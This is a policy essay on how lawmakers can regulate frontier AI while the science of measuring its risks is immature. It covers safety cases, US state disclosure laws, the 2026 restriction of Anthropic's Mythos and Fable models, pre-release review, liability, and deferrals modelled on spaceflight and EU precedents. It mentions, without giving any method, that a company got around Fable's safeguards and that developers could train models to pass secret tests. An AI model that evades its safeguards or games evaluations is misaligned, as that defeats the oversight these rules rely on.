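A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and provides evidence for each. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people.

Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model won't help novices build a biological weapon. The argument might need three things to be true: the safeguards block dangerous requests, monitoring catches people who get around them, and thieves can't steal the weights. If the evidence justifies 90% confidence in each claim and the claims are independent, the developer can be only 73% confident in all three (0.9³ = 0.729). Laying the argument out this way shows a regulator where it is weakest, but the 90% figures are hard to justify. For safeguards, for example,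 testers can report how many hours an attack took, but nobody knows how to turn hours into a probability.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years.

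None of the three state laws requires a safety case. The EU Code comes close, because it calls for companies to give the regulator a detailed justification for considering a model's risks acceptable and to say what would invalidate it. The regulator does not have to approve the justification before the model is released.

### Margins, moving standards and later duties

The Code also calls for companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around. In the wet-lab trial, for example, models multiplied a novice's chance of completing a task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range up to 2.62. If a developer's threshold were 2, the best estimate would fall below it and the top of the range above it. A large enough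 margin would lead the developer to add safeguards, but the Code doesn't fix the margin's size, so the developer has considerable room to decide whether they are needed.

Lawmakers can also handle uncertainty by setting a standard that changes as methods improve. The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art," so developers must use better methods as researchers find them, without new legislation. Companies and officials may disagree about what counts as state of the art, especially when the best available method is a trial that takes a year. The Code also expects independent outside evaluators to test models, but excuses a company that has searched and can't find qualified ones. This exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

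The American states rely more on adding to the law later. Illinois delays its audits, New York's office may consider new reporting duties, and a California department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

### Do disclosure duties give false comfort?

Official safety documents may lead people to believe that somebody has checked the models, and New York's law could easily be misread this way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, though the requirement sounds like a license. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less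 than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

There is little public evidence yet on how well companies comply. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its first anonymized summary isn't due until January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due a year later, and the engrossed Illinois bill sets a deadline of 2029. Claims that SB 53 has succeeded or failed are therefore mostly guesses. California's legislators did have a reason to replace voluntary reporting, since they found that some developers' reports were neither consistent nor sufficient.

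The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This deters lying, but it doesn't help readers who mistake a weak test for a strong one. Legislators could help those readers by requiring companies to state in each report how hard the testers tried and what result would have changed the company's decision. Repealing the disclosure duties would leave the same weak tests in place and make them harder for outsiders to criticize.

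### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, this prompted the White House to consider reviewing such models before release. A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the order on June 2 with a limit of 30 days.

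The order also set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Participation was voluntary. The order stated it did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). The White House science office said overseeing all new models would harm free speech and innovation (News Times' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026)).

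Ten days later the government used export controls to bar anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Officials cited national security, after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default.

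The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Attackers can use a hacking tool within hours, Congress had not assigned any agency to vet models, and the ban lasted less than three weeks. The ban's legal basis was weaker. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that, under the Commerce Department's own reading, the chance to obtain outputs that don't exist yet does not count as a release of technology. In May 2025, the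 department had also rescinded the rule that would have listed model weights as a controlled item. Just Security had argued that the executive order could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory support.

Other critics objected to the lack of rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary, although it agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Some suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," according to PYMNTS. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the "voluntary" order had in practice created involuntary licensing.

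The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The government has good reason to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. But it could still publish who decides, how long a review takes, what score triggers a restriction and how a company can appeal. It published none of this, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban ended because Anthropic had fixed a real problem or because officials decided there had never been one.

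### Mandatory review before release

Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, wants Congress to make the order's reviews mandatory and extend them beyond hacking to other severe risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights sees the government benchmark as a foundation for a mandatory system.

A law could require developers to submit models for testing without letting officials veto a release. This requirement could begin soon for hacking, where evaluators have their best tests. It would work less well for biology, where officials would have to rely on quick tests because an eight-week wet-lab trial would not fit into a 30-day review.

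A veto poses a harder problem because its usual model, drug approval, relies on the risk being measurable. A drug company can test its product on people like those who will take it, but AI evaluators can't run a comparable trial on future attackers.

Suppose 100 models come up for approval and five are dangerous. A test catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Officials would block three dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and approve two dangerous ones. That might still be worthwhile if each dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but developers and the public would have good reason to distrust the results. Nobody knows the real error rates, so officials couldn't calculate whether this was a good trade.

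Officials could instead make approval depend on things they can check, such as security, staffing and a working plan for withdrawing the model. Such a license could start before evaluation matures, but it would certify that the company was prepared, not that the model was safe.

A capability limit would depend even more on measurement, because it bans any model that scores too high, regardless of its safeguards. As the dispute over perplexity showed, such a limit can block the wrong models. Until researchers find a measure that tracks danger more closely, a binding limit mainly makes sense to people who want to slow AI development in general and can accept some arbitrary results.

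### Rules aimed at companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulation should apply to large AI developers rather than to models above a technical threshold. The law might cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. Financial regulators already supervise companies this way, partly because risky products change faster than rules.

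They argue mainly that computing power is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Deciding what to count is also hard, because developers train models on text that other models wrote, restart failed training runs, and may one day let models keep learning after release. Each state could count these differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

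This problem may already affect the state laws. They cover large companies but require release reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most Claude models released in 2026 reportedly took fewer. If those models also fall below the threshold when counted as the laws specify, Anthropic could release them without the reports the laws were meant to produce. A company-based rule would close this gap. It would also cover a company's activities before release, when a model may already be dangerous or could be stolen.

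A size threshold could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, and California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that they might need another law for that case. Revenue is also a worse measure than research spending, because a well-funded laboratory might spend billions of dollars before it sells anything. Still, regulators can verify spending far more easily than danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is a good way to decide whom to regulate, but it leaves open what those companies should have to do.

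### Liability and insurance

Liability can bind without an agreed test, because a court judges the company's conduct after harm occurs. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and similar disasters, and would have let the attorney general seek damages if they didn't. The newer California and New York laws rely on fines. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. New York's act gives victims no new right to sue, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

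Immature science still affects liability cases, because a judge has to decide what a careful developer would have done. The judge may look to industry practice, as Japan's Supreme Court did when it asked what TEPCO would have built. If the whole industry tests poorly, a company that did the same may seem to have acted reasonably.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for some of the risk in advance, but insurers would need to estimate how often disasters happen. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the expected annual loss is between $1 million and $100 million. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors in 1957. It required operators to buy the insurance that private companies would sell, had the government cover another $500 million, and capped liability at the total. That gave victims a source of compensation,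 but the cap meant that operators didn't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

Insurers may be more useful for checking a company's practices than for estimating catastrophic risk. They can refuse to cover a company that has weak security, keeps no record of incidents or won't allow an audit, even if they don't know how likely a disaster is.

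## How do deferrals and provisional rules end?

Lawmakers sometimes set a date for a deferral to end and then move it. In 2004 the US Congress barred most safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft for eight years, but it has extended the ban, which is still in force. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems, six days before most of them would have started. Provisional rules can also last too long, often because nobody has to decide whether to keep them.

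### Who controls the trigger

A law can use several devices to end a deferral or make officials revisit a provisional rule.

| Device | Who controls it | Who may gain from delay | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start date | The legislature | Companies that would have to comply | Lawmakers move the date |
| Start tied to a finding or a published standard | Whoever makes the finding or writes the standard | The same companies, who may also help write the standard | The finding never comes |
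| Expiry clause | Whoever can renew the rule | People who want the rule to end | A useful rule lapses through neglect |
| Scheduled review | Usually the agency that wrote the rule | Whoever prefers the rule as it is | The review comes late or changes nothing |
| Default if research is late | Lawmakers, in advance | Whoever the default favors | It rewards the people causing the delay |

Suppose a duty starts only when a committee publishes a testing standard. Complying will cost a company $2 million a month, and lending engineers to the committee costs $50,000 a month. If the company lends no engineers and the standard comes a month later as a result, it saves just over $2 million without obstructing anything.

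A default rule can reverse this incentive. If a cruder rule took effect whenever the standard was late, and cost the same company $3 million a month, the company would want the committee to finish. The WTO's food safety agreement also puts pressure on the side that benefits from delay, because it requires a government that keeps a provisional measure to look for better evidence.

### The spaceflight learning period

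The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private rocket launches in the United States and protects people on the ground. Under the 2004 law, it can't propose most rules for the safety of those on board during what Congress calls a "learning period". Companies must warn passengers in writing of the risks and tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle. The FAA may still regulate a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or nearly done so. It could have used this power after a Virgin Galactic test flight killed a pilot in 2014, but it issued no new rules, and the accident investigators had not recommended any.

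Supporters compare the learning period with the early years of aviation. Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* argues that engineers will learn more from hundreds and then thousands of flights than from analysis, and that rules should target practices proven unsafe. A SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could freeze early designs. The passengers have also accepted the risk, unlike the neighbors of a chemical plant. By November 2026, no tourist or government astronaut had died on a US commercial flight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*.

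Congress has extended the period at least seven times. The dates below come mainly from Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*.

| Year of law | Kind of law | Learning period ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Commercial space (original) | October 1, 2012 |
| 2012 | Aviation | October 1, 2015 |
| 2015 | Commercial space | October 1, 2023 |
| 2023 | Stopgap budget | January 1, 2024 |
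| 2023 | Stopgap aviation | March 9, 2024 |
| 2024 | Stopgap aviation | May 11, 2024 |
| 2024 | Aviation | January 1, 2025 |
| 2024 | Defense | January 1, 2028 |

Most of these laws were mainly about something else. The latest extension was in a 1,813-page defense bill, SpaceNews reported. A legislator who wanted the learning period to end would have had to vote against the whole bill or get the clause removed. SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic had also all asked for an extension at a Senate hearing in October 2023, according to Payload, and a House bill would have given them eight more years.

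### Readiness without a target

In 2015 Congress told the FAA to identify measures that might show when the industry and the agency were ready for regulation. The FAA delivered its list in October 2017, 14 months late. The measures included why people were flying, how many companies flew them, whether insurers would cover the flights, and how far the industry had agreed on voluntary standards.

Congress also ordered an independent assessment, for which the research organization RAND reviewed the available documents and interviewed people from government, industry and standards bodies. RAND's *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2023) found that many of the indicators were vague and that none had a target. Most of the people involved seemed unwilling to commit in advance to a result that would end the wait. The FAA had defended this looseness as giving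 Congress "maximum flexibility".

Some indicators could not have worked even with targets. One was the status of the learning period itself, so extending the period would count as evidence that the government wasn't ready to end it. Another was evidence of unsafe operations, but the FAA didn't specify whether this would mean that the industry needed rules or was too immature for them.

The FAA concluded in 2019 that no part of the industry was ready. It gave no conclusion in January 2022, and in September 2023 it said that both the industry and the agency were ready. This change may have been reasonable, since flights with people on board rose from one in 2019 to 12 in 2023, according to GAO, Congress's auditor, but nobody could check whether it was without targets for readiness. An industry committee that advised the FAA considered the same situation and said readiness would require routine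 flights at high rates, which "could take decades".

A trigger based on the safety record would have been no quicker. NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to show by calculation that the chance of losing a crew is no more than 1 in 270. Showing this from experience with 95% confidence would take about 800 flights in a row without losing a crew, or 67 years at 12 flights a year.

RAND recommended letting the ban expire, continuing work on voluntary standards and giving the FAA more money. It also found it was a mistake to treat the whole industry as either ready or unready. Several people it interviewed thought officials could start with data reporting and with performance standards for fire suppression, emergency exits and crew restraints. Detailed rules on vehicle design could come later, because the vehicles differ so much.

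The learning period also did little to make companies share what they learned. They treat their safety practices as proprietary, so RAND could not assess them directly, and it found no sign that the ban had helped the industry develop standards. The industry's own committee replied in April 2025 that slow progress on standards was consistent with the small number of flights. That is a fair point about detailed standards, but it doesn't explain why companies could not have reported their close calls in the meantime.

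### What will happen in 2028

The ban's expiry date had not changed by November 17, 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated its account. The FAA proposed rules that month on rocket flight-abort requirements and reentry risks, and plans a wider overhaul of launch licensing in 2027, according to *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026). These proposals leave the learning period in place.

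The FAA has fewer sources of formal advice than in 2023. It closed its standing industry committee in 2025. The temporary committee on passenger safety recommended better indicators but found no urgent need for a new approach, and it has since disbanded. Congress asked for no new reports on readiness when it granted the latest extension.

If the period ends on January 1, 2028, the FAA can only then begin proposing rules, so passengers will get no new protection that day. In 2023 the FAA expected the process to take about five years, including 18 months for the committee's advice. If the remaining three and a half years started in 2028, the final rule would arrive in mid-2031, almost 27 years after the original law.

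A different FAA deadline shows that a fixed date can hold. When the agency introduced new launch licensing rules, it let companies use the old ones for five years. That transition ended on schedule on March 9, 2026, and Blue Origin was among the operators that had moved to the new rules by then, according to the FAA. The replacement rules already existed, so companies that wanted to keep flying had a reason to prepare for them. No replacement rules are ready for the end of the learning period.

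### Europe's postponed AI duties

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if companies or officials use it for purposes such as hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement, or if it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Companies that sell these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, among other duties. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026.

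Companies were waiting for technical standards to turn these general duties into specific steps. A company that follows an officially recognized standard can presume it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original April 2025 deadline and later aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* partly attributes the postponement to this delay, since lawmakers wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the duties began.

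In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The draft tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. Once the Commission confirmed that enough support existed, companies would have six months to comply for stand-alone systems and 12 months for systems inside products. Without that confirmation, the duties would start anyway in December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

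The European Parliament and the member states kept those last dates and dropped the trigger, mainly to give companies legal certainty. The final law has what White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls a "fixed timeline". Stand-alone systems must comply from December 2, 2027, and systems inside products from August 2, 2028.

Under the Commission's version, the duties could have started earlier than the date lawmakers chose, but never later. If the Commission had confirmed on January 1, 2027, that the standards were ready, stand-alone systems would have had to comply from July 1, five months before lawmakers' date. If the standards had been late, both versions would have led to the same date. By dropping the confirmation trigger, lawmakers therefore removed the chance of earlier protection.

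Under the Commission's version, industry experts would have done much of the drafting, and companies could have postponed their duties for months by letting the standards slip. A fixed date removes the incentive to draft slowly, because companies must comply with or without a standard. FERC followed similar reasoning when it set a deadline for its standard on local solar storm peaks while the research was still under way.

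In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapping. After the November proposal, more than 100 civil society groups called the wider package a rollback of digital rights. The companies had a good argument about the missing standards, since a small firm can't easily work out for itself what adequate risk management looks like. That argument was weaker as a case for delaying every duty, because a company can keep records or assign someone to oversee a system without a finished standard.

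The delay may also let some systems avoid the rules permanently. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless the company later changes the design significantly. The amendment clarified this grace period but did not remove it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A hiring system first sold in early 2027 may therefore never have to meet rules that would have covered it under the original timetable.

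The original deadline of August 2026 was also a fixed date, and it was postponed. A company that prepared for it paid for compliance up to 16 months earlier than a competitor that bet on a postponement. If the standards are still incomplete in autumn 2027, companies will have a precedent for requesting another delay, and those that ignored the first deadline will have learned that doing so cost them little.

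### Provisional rules that stay

In 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, the EU limited liquids in carry-on bags to 100-millilitre containers. The regulation provided for a review every six months. In 2010 the EU decided to end the restriction by April 2013, when airports were supposed to have scanners that could detect explosives in bottles. It then abandoned that date because airports were not ready, and many still applied the limit in 2025.

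The danger was real, so this may have been the right decision each time. But officials also have a personal reason to keep such a rule. They will be blamed if they lift it and an attack follows, but they won't lose their jobs for keeping an unnecessary rule that delays millions of travelers by a few minutes each.

An expiry clause addresses this problem by requiring someone to defend the rule again, but it can also end a rule that has broad support. The US program that made high-risk chemical plants guard against terrorists expired in July 2023, although the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it. The clause was meant to make Congress decide whether to keep the program, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the program lapsed without a decision. Federal inspectors then lost their authority over the plants.

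In a more ambitious approach, planned adaptive regulation, a program commits in advance to producing new knowledge and revising its rules in response. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for this approach in US health, safety and environmental programs and found few examples. Many agencies fund research, and many must review their rules, but they seldom connect the two.

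Scheduled reviews have changed the federal limits on fine particles (soot), though they have run late. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years, and Congress paid for a large research program after the agency first set limits on fine particles in 1997. The next three reviews took six to nine years each, ending in 2006, 2012 and 2020. The EPA tightened a limit in each of the first two. It changed nothing in the third, but then reopened that decision and tightened the annual limit in 2024.

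The same five-year review requirement had much less effect on lead. The EPA set a limit for lead in outdoor air in 1978 and left it unchanged for 30 years, then cut it by 90% in 2008 after a lawsuit over its failure to carry out the reviews. Courts also had to set deadlines for the residual risk reviews of toxic air pollutants. These examples can't establish how often agencies across government carry out reviews, but they suggest that a review date works much better when somebody outside the agency can enforce it.

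The spaceflight reports show that a review can have little effect. The law required the reports but attached no consequence to their findings. Congress wanted an updated plan for the transition to regulation by March 2022. The FAA delivered it on September 29, 2023, two days before the learning period was due to end. The FAA concluded in it that the industry was ready, and RAND had recommended letting the ban expire, but Congress extended the ban.

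### A timetable for one AI duty

Suppose a legislature wants developers to screen requests about dangerous biology, but researchers still can't tell how much AI models help novices in a laboratory. The legislature could adopt a provisional rule requiring screening for any model that outscores most virologists on a written test, which is a poor measure of danger but quick to run.

The legislature also pays for the missing research. Three trials like the one that tested novices in 2025 would cost about $5.7 million, or about $1.1 million per developer if five developers split the bill.

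| Month | What has to happen | What follows if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developers start screening requests and pay for the trials | They pay daily fines |
| 3 | The agency hires independent laboratories | A second agency, named in the law, takes over the money and the task |
| 6 to 24 | The laboratories run three overlapping trials, each with the newest models available when it begins | The defaults below apply at month 30 |
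| 27 | The agency publishes the results and proposes to tighten, keep or drop the rule | Anyone affected can ask a court to order it to publish |
| 30 | The agency makes its decision | The defaults below apply |

The default depends on who caused the delay. If a developer held up the trials, for example by refusing to supply a model with its safeguards switched off, the rule continues to bind that developer until it cooperates, so developers can't escape the rule by obstructing the research. If the agency or a laboratory is late, the rule lasts another 12 months and then expires unless the agency adopts it again with reasons. This prevents the agency from keeping the rule indefinitely by neglecting the research. Collecting the research money at the start also matters, because developers would otherwise gain from persuading the legislature to cut the research budget.

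This timetable would be hard to run in some respects. The two sides would argue over who caused a delay, and the written test would need updating as models improved. The legislature could also move the dates, as Congress and the EU did.

The weakest point of this approach is that the trials may finish on time without a clear result. The 2025 trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If success rates stayed as low, three trials of that size would together have about a two-in-three chance of detecting it. So even if models did double the odds, the agency would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching month 30 without a clear result.

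Lawmakers could make the new trials larger, but they would still need to decide whether the rule continues or lapses if the results are inconclusive. If it continues, developers bear the cost of a rule that may be unnecessary, and if it lapses, the public bears the risk. The legislature would have to choose before the trials began, when neither side knew which results it would want to dispute.
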